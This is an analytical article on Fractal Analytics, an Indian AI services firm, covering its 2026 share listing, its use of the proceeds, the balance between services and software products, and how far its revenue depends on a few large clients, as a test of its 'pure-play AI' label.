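# Fractal Analytics: its business model and the "pure-play AI" label

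## The company and its February 2026 share sale

Fractal Analytics is an Indian company that analyses data and builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for large businesses, most of them in packaged goods and retail, technology and telecoms, healthcare, or banking and insurance. It works from Mumbai and New York, and had 5,722 employees in September 2025. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from the United States and about a twelfth from India. Its shares began trading on India's two main stock exchanges on 16 February 2026. White & Case, the law firm that advised the banks running the share sale, called Fractal the country's first "pure-play" AI firm to list. A pure-play company has only one line of business. The press took up the phrase, as in National Herald's *India's first pure-play AI firm lists at a discount* (2026).

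Clients pay Fractal for help with decisions. A bank, for example, has to choose which loan applicants to accept. An analyst can use the records of past borrowers to find which facts about them tended to go with default, then score each new applicant on those facts. The bank lends to applicants who score above a minimum it has set. The blog A Junior VC (2025) credits Fractal with building India's first credit models in the company's early years. Fractal now reports its business in two segments. Fractal.ai includes its AI services, along with AI products that run mainly on Cogentiq, its platform of ready-made software agents, tools and connectors for building AI systems inside a client company. Fractal Alpha includes separate AI businesses that Fractal started or bought, which sell subscriptions or licences.

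Indian companies count large sums in crore. One crore is ten million, so ₹1 crore is roughly $110,000 at the exchange rate of the share sale. Fractal's fiscal year ends on 31 March, so FY25 ended on 31 March 2025. Fractal's revenue that year was ₹2,765 crore, of which the Fractal Alpha segment brought in about 2%. The company has grown since, and Fractal Analytics' *Fractal delivers its first ever $100 million revenue quarter* (2026) covers the quarter that ended in September 2026.

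### From Fractal Communications to Apax and TPG

The company's founders registered it in Mumbai on 28 March 2000 as Fractal Communications Limited. It became Fractal Technologies on 28 March 2001 and Fractal Analytics on 7 May 2004. In the notice of allotment that closed the share sale, Fractal Analytics (2026) explains both changes by saying that the new name fitted the business better. The company became private in 2013 and public again in May 2024, ahead of the listing, but these changes concerned only its legal form. Its name has included "Analytics" for more than twenty years and has never included "AI". This history shows that the business is much older than the "pure-play AI" label, though it does not establish what the firm does today.

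According to A Junior VC, Fractal's first decade included the dot-com bust, the departure of two founders and the loss of General Motors as a client during the financial crisis, all of which it survived. When the founders tried to raise money in 2006 and 2007, venture firms liked the field but wanted a dispute among the founders settled first. The two founders still at Fractal are Srikanth Velamakanni, the chief executive, and Pranay Agrawal, who sits on the board.

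Fractal's large outside investment came from two private equity firms, Apax and TPG, which buy stakes in companies to sell later at a profit. Apax had held its stake for six years by July 2025, according to a person quoted in *Fractal Analytics to file draft papers for $500 million IPO* (Priyamvada C, 2025), which implies that it invested in about 2019. TPG invested $360 million in January 2022, taking Fractal's valuation past $1 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India*. In July 2025 existing shareholders privately sold about $170 million of shares at a valuation of $2.4 billion. A public listing would give both firms a market in which to sell their shares.

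### The offer

On 12 August 2025, Fractal filed draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It was the firm's second attempt to go public, according to IndianStartupNews' *Fractal Analytics files DRHP with SEBI to raise Rs 4900 crore* (2025). The draft set the offering at ₹4,900 crore, but by February 2026 Fractal had cut it by 42%, to ₹2,834 crore. TechCrunch reports that it did so on its bankers' advice.

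The total includes both new shares and an offer for sale. The company keeps the money from the new shares. In the offer for sale, existing holders sell shares they already own and keep the proceeds. The Week's *AI solutions provider Fractal Analytics files draft papers* (2025) lists the sellers in the draft, and the notice of allotment gives the final amounts.

| | Draft, August 2025 (₹ crore) | Final, February 2026 (₹ crore) | Seller's average cost per share (₹) | Part of holding sold |
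|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinag Bidco (Apax) | 1,462.6 | 880.9 | 173 | 31% |
| TPG Fett Holdings (TPG) | 1,999.6 | 450.0 | 642 | 12% |
| GLM Family Trust | 129.0 | 450.0 | none (a gift) | 19% |
| Satya Kumari and Rao Venkateswara Remala | 29.5 | 29.5 | 2 | 62% |
| **Offer for sale** | **3,620.7** | **1,810.4** | | |
| **New shares** | **1,279.3** | **1,023.5** | | |
| **Whole offer** | **4,900.0** | **2,833.9** | | |

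Most of the cut came from the existing shareholders' offer for sale, which halved, while the issue of new shares shrank by a fifth. The company's part of the money therefore rose from 26% to 36%. TPG withdrew more than three-quarters of what it had planned to sell, while the GLM Family Trust sold three and a half times its original amount. The sellers' purchase costs may explain why TPG held back, though none of the parties has confirmed this. At the final price of ₹900 a share, Apax got back more than five times what it had paid, and TPG only 1.4 times. The Remalas, whom IndianStartupNews describes as a couple of early investors, sold the largest proportion of their holding, but that holding was tiny.

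No promoter sold shares in the offer. Under Indian law, a promoter is someone the offer document names as founding or controlling the company. Fractal names five: Velamakanni, Agrawal, Chetana Kumar, Narendra Kumar Agrawal and Rupa Krishnan Agrawal.

Fractal took bids from 9 to 11 February in a price band of ₹857 to ₹900 a share. Investors bid for about 2.7 times the shares on offer, and the final price was ₹900. Demand was strongest among institutions. Fractal's employees bid for only about half of the shares reserved for them, despite a discount of ₹85 a share. The shares began trading on 16 February, opening at ₹876 on the National Stock Exchange.

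### What the new money is for

The new shares raised ₹959.3 crore for Fractal after expenses. Indian rules require an outside agency to monitor how a newly listed company spends such money, and Fractal Analytics' *Monitoring Agency Report for the quarter ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives the results for the first months.

| Purpose | Planned (₹ crore) | Spent by 30 June 2026 (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|
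| Repaying the debt of Fractal's US subsidiary | 264.9 | 264.9 |
| Laptops | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| New offices in India | 121.1 | 0 |
| Research, development, sales and marketing in Fractal Alpha | 355.1 | 0 |
| Acquisitions, other strategic initiatives and general corporate purposes | 161.1 | 0 |

The largest sum goes to the smaller segment, Fractal Alpha, which made a loss in FY25 on revenue of ₹64 crore. Fractal plans to invest more than five times that revenue in the segment, which may mean it wants more of its income to come from subscriptions and licences. The money for laptops and offices seems meant for the existing business, which needs equipment and desks for a growing staff. Both readings are tentative because much of the planned spending has yet to happen. By the end of June, Fractal had paid off the American debt and bought some laptops, but most of the remaining money was in fixed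 deposits at two banks. It is scheduled to spend ₹154.5 crore on Fractal Alpha by March 2027.

In November 2026 Velamakanni told Reuters that Fractal was in talks with 20 to 25 start-ups that it might buy (VCCircle, *Fractal in talks with up to 25 AI startups for acquisitions*, 2026). The ₹161.1 crore for acquisitions, about $18 million, also has to cover general corporate purposes, so more than a few small purchases would need other funding.

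### How far to trust the offer documents

Nearly everything known about Fractal's finances before the listing comes from documents it wrote to sell shares. An Indian company files such documents in stages. It first sends a draft to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Shortly before bidding, it files a red herring prospectus, which describes the business, accounts and risks in full but omits the final price and number of shares. Fractal's is dated 2 February 2026. After bidding closes, the company adds the missing figures and files the final prospectus, which Fractal did on 11 February. Applicants also get a short summary, Fractal Analytics' *In the Nature of Abridged Prospectus* (2026).

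The stage of the prospectus matters because much of the press coverage of Fractal relies on the August draft. Goldman Sachs, one of the four banks that managed the sale, told investors not to rely on that draft because the later version might differ materially. The table of sellers shows how much could change. Filing a prospectus with SEBI also does not mean the regulator endorses it or guarantees its accuracy.

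The annual accounts are the audited part of the prospectus. They consist of the balance sheet, profit and loss statement, cash flows and notes, restated to put several years on a comparable basis. Some of the measures Fractal favours are its own calculations from those accounts. For example, Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with items such as the cost of staff share options also excluded. The descriptions of the company's strategy and strengths are management's own view.

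Statements about the market and Fractal's rank in it mostly come from a report by the research firm Everest Group. Fractal disclosed in the draft, a chapter of which India Infoline reproduces, that it had commissioned and paid for the report for the offer. Everest Group's *Industry Overview* (2026) describes its contents as research opinions, not statements of fact. Fractal Analytics' *Basis of Offer Price* (2026) calls the company "India's leading pure-play enterprise AI company" and cites the Everest report for the phrase. A paid report can still be right, and Everest Group has no ownership tie to Fractal. But the phrase given to investors is the opinion of a firm that Fractal hired, so it needs checking against the accounts.

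### Two weak points, and the question they raise

Fractal's uneven earnings are one reason for caution. It made a profit of ₹194 crore in FY23, a loss of ₹55 crore in FY24 and a profit of ₹221 crore in FY25. EBITDA went from 22.0% of revenue to 4.4% and then to 14.4%. The FY23 profit depended on an exceptional item, a gain reported separately because it is unusual. Without exceptional items, Fractal lost ₹210 crore before tax that year. Fractal listed its past losses among the top five risks in its abridged prospectus. Probably because of this record, it did not meet the ordinary profit test for a listing, which requires an operating profit in each of the three preceding years. It had to use an alternative route that reserves at least 75% of the shares for institutions and leaves small investors no more than 10%.

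The other weak point is the company's dependence on Velamakanni and Agrawal, who have been with it since its incorporation. The brokerage ICICI Direct (2026) reasonably counted their long experience as a strength that gives the company stability, but that stability could suffer if they left. Neither the five risks in the abridged prospectus nor the longer list in the price-band advertisement mentions this possibility.

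In the same advertisement, Fractal Analytics (2026) told investors that no listed company, in India or elsewhere, has a similar business model. If so, buyers had no close comparison for judging these swings in profit or the price of ₹900 a share, and had to rely partly on the label. A company that mostly sells software, one that mostly sells the time of skilled staff and one that develops AI models can all call themselves AI companies, though their costs and prospects differ greatly. What kind of business is Fractal, and does "pure-play AI" describe it?

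## Services and products: what Fractal sells

A company that knows how to score loan applicants can make money from that knowledge by selling work or by selling software. To sell work, it sends a team to a bank, builds a scoring model from the bank's own records and charges for the team's time. A second bank needs a second team or has to wait for the first one, so revenue grows roughly in step with staff. To sell software, the company writes one scoring program and licenses it to many banks. The program is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so the hundredth bank adds revenue and hardly any staff.

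Most technology companies combine services and products. Software firms employ people to install their products, and services firms reuse code from one job in the next so that the same staff can finish more jobs. The mix varies widely, and Fractal's is heavily weighted towards services. Velamakanni told analysts in Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Q1 FY2027 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that licences brought in 3% of the company's revenue in the quarter to June 2026.

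| Part of Fractal | What the client gets | Work or software? |
|---|---|---|
| AI services (Fractal.ai segment) | A team that builds a system for that client | Work |
| Cogentiq and the products on it (mainly Fractal.ai segment) | Licensed software, sometimes with engineers to fit it | Mostly software |
| Asper.ai (Fractal Alpha segment) | A subscription to planning software for consumer goods companies | Software |
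| Analytics Vidhya (Fractal Alpha segment) | Courses, certificates and training in AI | In between: a standard course can have many buyers, but tailored training takes staff time |
| Qure.ai (an associate, outside Fractal's revenue) | Software that reads medical scans | Software |

### One project, from problem to use

Fractal Analytics' *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes several projects, including one for an unnamed client whose sales representatives call on doctors. If a doctor asked, for example, which patients a treatment suited or how it compared with a competitor's, the representative had to send the question to medical and compliance teams. A verified answer took three or four days.

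Fractal's new-client teams first look for a problem of this kind that is small enough to start on and useful enough to lead to more work. The company then asks what the client's staff have to decide, and after that which data, algorithms and systems they need. In this case, the representative has to decide what to tell the doctor, using only material the client has already approved. A general chatbot would be a poor choice because it might draw on unapproved material.

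Fractal and a client usually sign a master agreement with the general terms, then a separate statement of work under it for each project. According to the draft prospectus chapter on India Infoline, the statement of work sets the scope, timing, price and performance criteria.

Specialists in AI, engineering, design and the client's industry then build the system. They work in business units for particular industries and regions, so this client would probably belong to healthcare and life sciences. A "client business partner" leads the account. Teams that Fractal calls solution factories write software for several business units to reuse. The factories build on Cogentiq, and the client's team can adapt Cogentiq's ready-made agents and connectors instead of writing everything again. Fractal adopted this arrangement for FY27, so it is partly a plan for how projects should run.

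For the sales representatives, Fractal built a system of AI agents that searches the approved medical and scientific content, writes an answer, cites its sources and attaches a confidence score. Further automatic checks test the quality of the answer. Fractal says the representatives now get answers in seconds, which outsiders cannot confirm without knowing who the client is. The example still shows how one job can combine custom work with software. Someone has to fit the system to this client's own approved documents and compliance rules, but the software for searching, citing and scoring could serve another client with few changes.

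### How clients pay

Whether Fractal gains from reusing that machinery depends on the contract. Its draft prospectus lists four kinds.

| Contract | What sets the fee | If Fractal needs fewer hours than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Time and material | The staff assigned or hours worked, at agreed rates | Fractal earns less |
| Fixed price | A price for a set scope, agreed at signing | The fee stays the same and Fractal keeps the saving |
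| Output-based | Agreed milestones or a final result | The fee stays the same and Fractal keeps the saving |
| Subscription or licence | The right to use a product | The fee does not depend on hours |

Fixed prices also put the risk of delay on Fractal. Suppose it agrees to a price of ₹10 crore for a project it expects to cost ₹8 crore. If delays raise the cost to ₹12 crore, the price stays the same and Fractal loses ₹2 crore. Outside retainer contracts, Fractal records revenue in proportion to the costs it has incurred, so after spending ₹2 crore, a quarter of the expected ₹8 crore, it records a quarter of the price, or ₹2.5 crore.

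Velamakanni gave analysts a simpler split in July 2026. Contracts priced by input, mainly staff time, made up 58% of revenue. The other 42% came from licences and from contracts priced by output or by outcome, where the fee depends on the business result. He wants to raise that share to 60% over the next few quarters. It is unclear which group includes fixed-price contracts. Stock Analysis' *Fractal Analytics Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) summarises an earlier call, on the quarter to December 2025, in which output-based contracts were credited with some of the gain in margins.

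Software licences account for only about three points of the 42%. The other 39 points are payment for work that Fractal prices by its result, so the company could reach 60% without selling any more software. That would still be an important change to its business, because AI tools are cutting the hours that many tasks take, and a firm that charges by the hour passes most of that saving to its clients.

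### What Cogentiq contains, and who pays for it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out in steps, using other software where needed. Cogentiq has agents for common business tasks and connects them to a client's existing databases and business systems. It also coordinates agents that share a task. It includes security controls, records for auditors, and "low-code" features that let people assemble a system with little programming. Clients can run models from different suppliers on it, which Velamakanni argues appeals to companies that worry about losing access to a model they depend on.

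Fractal sells more specialised products on top of the platform:

- Cogentiq Underwriting helps insurers and lenders assess risk and gives reasons for its assessments.
- Cogentiq eCommerce helps packaged goods companies avoid running out of stock online and decide where to spend on advertising.
- Cogentiq Invoice to Cash automates the steps between sending a bill and receiving the money.
- Cogentiq CX handles customer enquiries in contact centres and assists the human agents there. It uses technology from Senseforth.ai, a company that Fractal bought.
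- Cogentiq Health, also called Vaidya.ai, supports medical decisions.

An insurer's underwriter, for example, has to decide whether to accept an applicant and at what price. An AI agent might collect the application from one system and past claims from another, assess the risk and show the underwriter the reasons for its assessment. Most insurers make this decision in broadly similar ways, so one product could have many buyers, but somebody still has to connect it to each insurer's own records and rules.

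Some clients pay for Cogentiq separately. It had more than ten clients by July 2026, when Velamakanni described the deals as "completely product-led". He said in the same answer that they could include some implementation work and some work by forward-deployed engineers, who adapt a supplier's software inside the client's business. Fractal also uses Cogentiq in its own services projects to standardise parts that its staff would otherwise rebuild. Its value there may come from saving staff time, which would not appear as licence revenue.

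This double use makes Cogentiq's revenue hard to count. In July, Velamakanni had not decided whether to count only licences or to include engineers' fees as well, but he promised to report a figure the following quarter. A figure that included the fees would not show how much software Fractal sells, because those fees pay for engineers' work even when the contract is for Cogentiq.

### The two segments do not separate services from products

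Fractal Analytics gives these results for its two segments in the abridged prospectus, here converted to crore:

| ₹ crore | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | Half-year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal.ai revenue | 1,969.1 | 2,161.5 | 2,703.7 | 1,518.4 |
| Fractal Alpha revenue | 19.0 | 36.5 | 64.4 | 45.1 |
| Less sales between segments | −2.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 | −4.5 |
| **Total revenue** | **1,985.4** | **2,196.3** | **2,765.4** | **1,559.0** |
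| Fractal Alpha revenue as a share of total | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Fractal.ai segment result | −31.5 | 123.3 | 378.8 | 217.7 |
| Fractal Alpha segment result | −61.6 | −49.4 | −28.3 | −6.6 |

In two years, Fractal Alpha more than tripled its revenue from a tiny base and halved its loss, but in FY25 it still spent about ₹1.44 for every rupee it earned. Fractal.ai brought in all the profit and nearly all the revenue.

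Fractal's segments, Fractal.ai and Fractal Alpha, separate the main firm from a few businesses with their own management. They do not separate services from products. Fractal.ai includes AI products as well as services, among them most of what runs on Cogentiq, and Fractal Alpha includes a training company. In both the abridged prospectus and the draft's discussion of results, Fractal breaks down Fractal.ai's revenue by industry and by region, but not between services and products.

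The 3% that Velamakanni gave in July is a better guide, since it covers licences across the whole company. On revenue of ₹912.5 crore, that is about ₹27 crore for the quarter. Asper.ai probably accounted for around half. Its subscriptions were worth about $5.7 million a year in June 2025, or roughly ₹13 crore a quarter at the mid-2026 exchange rate, and its revenue was flat over the following year. That would leave about ₹14 crore for all of Fractal's other licences, including Cogentiq. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be very far off for licences to be an important part of the Fractal.ai segment.

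Comparing the segments over time has also become harder. During the quarter to June 2026, Fractal moved its education technology teams and iqigai, an AI product for assessing job applicants, from Fractal.ai into Analytics Vidhya. Its results filing for that quarter records the transfer as a slump sale, an Indian term for selling a whole business for one lump sum (Fractal Analytics, 2026). Fractal restated its FY26 segment figures to reflect the move, so they no longer exactly match those in the prospectus.

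Fractal now groups its offerings differently when it sells to clients. "AI-led transformation" means redesigning a business process, "AI foundations" means preparing a client's data and technology, and "AI for work and workforce" means training staff and changing how they work. Each category mixes services with products, and all three include Cogentiq, so this grouping doesn't help identify software revenue either.

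### Asper.ai, Analytics Vidhya and Qure.ai

By July 2026 Fractal Alpha contained only two businesses. One of them, Asper.ai, grew out of Samya.ai, a company Fractal bought, and sells software to consumer goods companies, manufacturers and retailers. The software combines pricing, promotion planning and demand forecasting in one system, because each affects the others. If a soft drink maker offers a discount, for example, sales rise and its factory has to be ready to meet the demand.

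Twenty packaged goods companies used Asper.ai in June 2026. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had risen 59% in a year to $9 million, but its recorded revenue for the quarter was flat. Ashwath Bhat, then Fractal's chief financial officer, said revenue lags client signings and that he expected a stronger second half of the year. If he is right, Asper.ai's recorded revenue should rise sharply by March 2027, so investors can use it as a fairly reliable check on the recurring figure.

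Analytics Vidhya teaches generative AI, machine learning and data engineering, and runs a large online community for data scientists. Fractal first bought a majority stake, then paid ₹48.7 crore for the remaining 44.08% and became the sole owner on 22 November 2025, according to Trendlyne. That price values the whole business at about ₹110 crore. Analytics Vidhya's revenue grew 57% in the year to the June 2026 quarter. Fractal can sell the same course many times, as with software, but this growth comes from teaching people about AI, so investors can learn little from it about demand for Fractal's AI systems.

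The segment's gross margin was 65% in that quarter, against 46% for the whole group. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving clients, and one would expect it to be higher in a business that sells the same thing repeatedly. The segment still lost ₹14 crore, up from ₹4 crore a year earlier. Bhat attributed most of the increase to the teams that had moved in from Fractal.ai. But he also said that Fractal had restated the previous year on the same basis, and if so, the move alone cannot explain the wider loss. Higher spending on Analytics Vidhya's products, which he also mentioned, seems the better explanation.

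Qure.ai is the clearest example of a software business that Fractal started, but its sales are not part of Fractal's revenue. Fractal launched it in 2016. Its software examines medical images for signs of tuberculosis, lung cancer and stroke, and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Fractal stopped treating Qure.ai as a subsidiary on 1 April 2022, when it judged that it no longer had control. This change produced the exceptional gain in FY23. Qure.ai is now an associate, a company that Fractal can influence but does not control, so Fractal's accounts include a share of its profit or loss, currently 31.5%.

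In the quarter to June 2026, Qure.ai's revenue rose 160% to ₹24 crore. Fractal's share of its loss was ₹23 crore, which implies a total loss of about ₹73 crore, three times Qure.ai's revenue. Bhat said Qure.ai usually earns more in the second half of the year and that its order backlog had grown from around ₹20 crore to more than ₹100 crore. Qure.ai may become a valuable holding for Fractal's shareholders, but it cannot make Fractal's own sales look more like a software company's unless Fractal takes control again.

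### Two tests: staff cost and revenue per employee

Fractal's segments do not show how much of its business is services, but its spending on staff indicates that it mostly sells its employees' work. Pay and benefits were 81.0% of revenue in FY23, 79.1% in FY24 and 72.5% in FY25. These figures exclude share options, which cost another 2.9% of revenue in FY25, and contractors from outside agencies, whom Fractal counts under other expenses.

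Part of the fall of 8.5 percentage points comes from a drop in unusual bonuses, but the rest could be a sign that Fractal is moving towards software. Staff costs included ₹92 crore of retention bonuses from acquisitions and cash bonuses tied to share options in FY23, and ₹52 crore in FY25. Without these bonuses, the share barely changed between FY23 (76.4%) and FY24 (76.2%), then fell sharply to 70.6% in FY25.

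Product sales explain little of that improvement. Between FY23 and FY25, Fractal Alpha added ₹45 crore of revenue, while the whole company added ₹780 crore. Products inside Fractal.ai may have helped, but licences were still only 3% of all revenue a year later. In the draft prospectus, Fractal credits higher prices, fuller use of staff time, changes in the mix and location of its staff, and better internal technology, all of which a well-run services firm can achieve.

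Revenue per employee points the same way. The calculation divides a year's revenue by the average of the headcounts at its start and end.

| | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (₹ crore) | 2,196.3 | 2,765.4 |
| Employees at start of year | 4,221 | 4,639 |
| Employees at end of year | 4,639 | 5,254 |
| Average employees | 4,430 | 4,947 |
| **Revenue per average employee (₹ million)** | **5.0** | **5.6** |

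Revenue per employee rose again in FY26, to just under ₹6 million, on revenue of ₹3,299.7 crore and a little over 5,800 staff at the end of the year. But most of Fractal's clients pay in foreign currencies, and the rupee has weakened. In dollars, revenue per employee was about $66,000 in FY25 and about $65,000, annualized, in the quarter to June 2026, when Fractal had revenue of $97 million and just over 6,000 staff. Nearly all the apparent gain since FY25 therefore comes from the exchange rate. If products were becoming a large part of the business, revenue per employee should be rising in dollars too.

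Persistent Systems, an Indian company that builds and maintains software for clients, had revenue of about $1.4 billion in FY25 and roughly 24,000 staff, or about $58,000 per employee. Its revenue has since grown to $487.6 million in the quarter to September 2026, according to Business Today's *Persistent Systems shares* (2026). At that rate, a staff of about 30,000 would give it the same revenue per employee as Fractal has now. Salesforce, an American company that sells subscriptions to business software, had revenue of about $38 billion in its year to January 2025 and around 75,000 staff, or about $500,000 per employee.

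Fractal earns about as much per employee as Persistent and roughly an eighth as much as Salesforce. The gap with Salesforce overstates the difference between their business models, because Fractal and Persistent employ many people in India, where salaries and fees are lower. Even with a generous adjustment for that, Fractal's figure would still look unlike a software company's.

### The case that products will grow

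Velamakanni and Agrawal accept that products are a small part of Fractal's business today, but argue that AI will change this. In their letter to shareholders, they write that models are becoming cheaper and that companies can choose among more suppliers. They argue that models still lack knowledge of a client's business, such as why the client made a pricing decision or which of its rules can change. They expect clients to pay for a platform, such as Cogentiq, that holds this knowledge, works with any model and controls what agents may do. On this view, better models would make Cogentiq more useful.

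In November 2026 Velamakanni told analysts that Cogentiq provides the "harness" for AI, meaning the software around a model that gives it data, tools and limits. He said that in many competitive situations Cogentiq beats every alternative, including systems that clients build themselves. That is the company's own assessment, and the analysts' rankings that Fractal lists in its annual report are more favourable to its services than to its products. AIM Research placed Fractal among the leaders in four kinds of data and AI services in 2025, but called it a "seasoned vendor", not a leader, among platforms for AI agents in 2026.

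The founders' argument also has a gap. If knowledge of each business is the scarce resource, somebody has to gather it from that business's databases, documents and staff, and that work could increase Fractal's services revenue as much as its licence revenue. In the quarter to June 2026, Fractal won one of the largest contracts in its history, to build AI foundations for a healthcare company and modernise its data.

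In the latest figures, products grew faster than the rest of the company. Product revenue reached an annual rate of more than ₹150 crore in the quarter to September 2026, up 39% in a year, according to Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics posts first $100 mn revenue quarter* (2026). Total revenue for the quarter grew 20% to ₹956.5 crore, and products made up 4% of it, up from about 3.4% a year earlier. The 4% may not be comparable with July's 3%, because a products business can include fees other than licences. If both growth rates continued, products would take more than six years to reach 10% of revenue.

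Fractal has also been trying to sell products for a long time. Before 2010 it had developed Pincer, which helped companies set prices, and Eavesdrop, which analysed opinions about companies. By 2015 it had added Concordia, Customer Genomics and Trial Run, but none of these products turned Fractal into a software company. Cogentiq may do better, since most of the specialised products Fractal built on it are about a year old or less, and Fractal has just put senior managers in charge of selling them. But Velamakanni has warned that product deals are much smaller than services deals. Asper.ai's subscriptions average about $450,000 a year per client, so Fractal would need about nine more clients paying that much to raise products' share of its revenue by one percentage point.

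## Large clients and how much depends on them

Fractal wants to earn at least $2 million a year from each client, and as much as $100 million from some. An average Asper.ai subscription brings in less than a quarter of that minimum, so a client has to buy several products, or a good deal of services work, to reach it. During Fractal Analytics' *Q4 and FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), a private investor asked why the company did not help smaller businesses grow. Velamakanni answered that it is harder to build reliable, profitable revenue of $2 million to $3 million a year with them. He expects to offer them self-service versions of Cogentiq and other platforms later.

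After a first project, Fractal tries to sell the same client more each year. According to the draft prospectus chapter on India Infoline, Fractal takes on further problems in the same department, moves a successful system to new locations, and approaches other departments. Velamakanni named PepsiCo as a key client in Fractal Analytics' *Fractal Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). PepsiCo has packaging lines with more than 300 settings that operators found hard to adjust by hand, and Fractal built a system that adjusts them automatically. If the system works on one line, PepsiCo has a reason to buy it for others.

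By March 2025, Fractal worked with ten of the world's 20 largest packaged goods companies and ten of the 20 largest in healthcare and life sciences. Its clients also included eight of the top 20 in technology, media and telecoms and five of the top 20 retailers, but only three of the top 20 in banking and insurance.

### Must Win Clients

Fractal calls the companies it concentrates on Must Win Clients. The draft prospectus defines them as "enterprises that meet one of the three criteria":

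- over $10 billion in revenue
- over $20 billion in market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares
- over 30 million end-customers

The brokerage HDFC Securities adds the condition that Fractal has recorded revenue from the company in the past 12 months. Despite the name, the published count of Must Win Clients therefore covers companies that already pay Fractal. Fractal had 113 of them at the end of FY25, but only 53 of all its clients paid it more than $1 million that year. At least 60 of the 113 therefore paid at most half the $2 million target.

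The table combines figures from the price-band advertisement and Fractal Analytics' *Basis for Offer Price* (2026), a chapter of the red herring prospectus. The percentages are shares of revenue in the Fractal.ai segment.

| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 | Half-year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten clients | 51.1% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Top 20 clients | 67.0% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
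| Must Win Clients | 89.8% | 89.8% | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Number of Must Win Clients | 107 | 110 | 113 | 122 |
| Clients paying over $1 million a year | 45 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| Clients paying over $20 million a year | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The Must Win Clients' share of segment revenue fell by nine percentage points in FY25, even though Fractal Analytics says it focuses on them. Revenue from these clients grew 12% that year, but revenue from all other clients rose from ₹219 crore to ₹520 crore, which accounted for more than half of the segment's growth. Fractal reported the fall in its price-band advertisement but gave no reason. Some of the fall may be due to reclassification, since a client whose market value drops below $20 billion can leave the group and still pay Fractal as much as before. The share recovered to 83% in the quarter to December 2025 and 85% in the quarter to June 2026, so Fractal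 does not seem to be moving towards smaller clients.

### What losing one client would cost

The top ten clients paid Fractal ₹1,453.7 crore in FY25, an average of about ₹145 crore, or $17 million, each. Losing a client of that average size would have cut revenue by 5.3%. Revenue grew 10.3% at constant exchange rates in the year to the September 2026 quarter, according to Makhana Mornings' *Fractal’s growth story looks different through currency and cash* (2026). At that pace, Fractal would need about six months to replace the lost revenue.

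Profit could fall far more sharply, depending on what happened to the client's team. Fractal made ₹211 crore in FY25 before tax and exceptional items. If it could move the whole team to other paid work at once, it would lose only the gross profit on the account, about ₹67 crore. If the team sat idle for a year, it would lose the full ₹145 crore, more than two-thirds of its FY25 profit. The actual loss would probably be between the two.

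Revenue is also more concentrated in the biggest accounts than the average suggests. In FY25 five clients paid more than $20 million each, and only one other paid more than $10 million. The top ten paid about $172 million in total. The sixth-largest client paid at most $20 million and the next four at most $10 million each, so the top five paid at least $112 million, which is at least a third of the segment's revenue.

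The largest client accounted for 9.8% of revenue in FY25, according to Outlook Business' *Fractal Files for ₹4,900 Crore IPO* (2025), which draws on the August draft. In the abridged prospectus, Fractal Analytics put the share at 8.2% for the half-year to September 2025, which is still about ₹250 crore ($29 million) a year.

### Net revenue retention

Fractal measures its success at selling more to existing clients by net revenue retention, which is this period's revenue from the clients it had at the start of the period, divided by what those clients paid in the previous period. Suppose two clients paid ₹10 crore each last year. This year one pays ₹13 crore and the other ₹11 crore, while a new client pays ₹3 crore. Net revenue retention excludes the new client, so it is ₹24 crore divided by ₹20 crore, or 120%.

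The Fractal.ai segment's figure was 151.0% in FY23, 110.2% in FY24, 121.3% in FY25 and 114.0% in the half-year to September 2025. Fractal later reported 117% for FY26. Existing clients appear to have paid at least 10% more in every period, but the measure has several gaps.

One is its treatment of clients who leave. Suppose a third client in the example had paid ₹5 crore last year and nothing this year. If Fractal counts that loss, retention falls to 96% (₹24 crore divided by ₹25 crore). If it leaves the client out, retention stays at 120%. The definition in the prospectus seems to require counting such losses, but Fractal's results fit leaving them out. If the FY24 retention figure of 110.2% included lost clients, the segment's revenue should have grown by at least 10.2%, since new clients could only have added to it, but it grew 9.8%.

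Bhat's explanation of Fractal's reported 20% growth in the nine months to December 2025 also suggests that net revenue retention excludes clients who have left. He attributed 15 percentage points to existing clients and six to new ones, then subtracted one for lost clients. The loss of a major client, which shareholders have most reason to fear, might therefore not lower net revenue retention at all. The distortion is small at present because few clients leave.

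Exchange rates have a larger effect. Fractal collects more than 90% of its revenue in foreign currencies, so a client that pays the same number of dollars appears to spend more when the rupee weakens. Retention was 117% in the quarter to June 2026. Without the currency effect, it would have been about 106%, assuming the weaker rupee raised existing clients' payments by the same percentage as total revenue.

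A few large accounts can also raise the figure even when many smaller ones don't grow. In FY25, revenue from the top ten clients rose by ₹273 crore, half of the segment's growth, and the number of clients paying over $20 million went from two to five. The 121.3% for that year is therefore a better guide to Fractal's largest clients than to its typical one.

### The unnamed technology clients

Consumer goods companies and retailers are Fractal's largest group of clients. Technology, media and telecoms came second in FY25, but healthcare has since overtaken them.

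| Industry | Share of segment revenue, FY23 | FY25 | Half-year to September 2025 | Revenue growth in the year to the June 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer packaged goods and retail | 40.9% | 39.3% | 37.5% | 19% |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 28.3% | 29.9% | 27.2% | −22% |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 11.1% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 69% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance | 14.4% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 36% |
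| Others, mainly energy, travel and industrials | 5.3% | 6.0% | 6.1% | not stated |

The prospectus chapter on the offer price names eight clients: Citibank, Costco, Franklin Templeton, Mars, Mondelez, Nationwide, Nestlé and Philips. None of them is a big software, internet or chip company, but the list is incomplete, since it ends with "among others".

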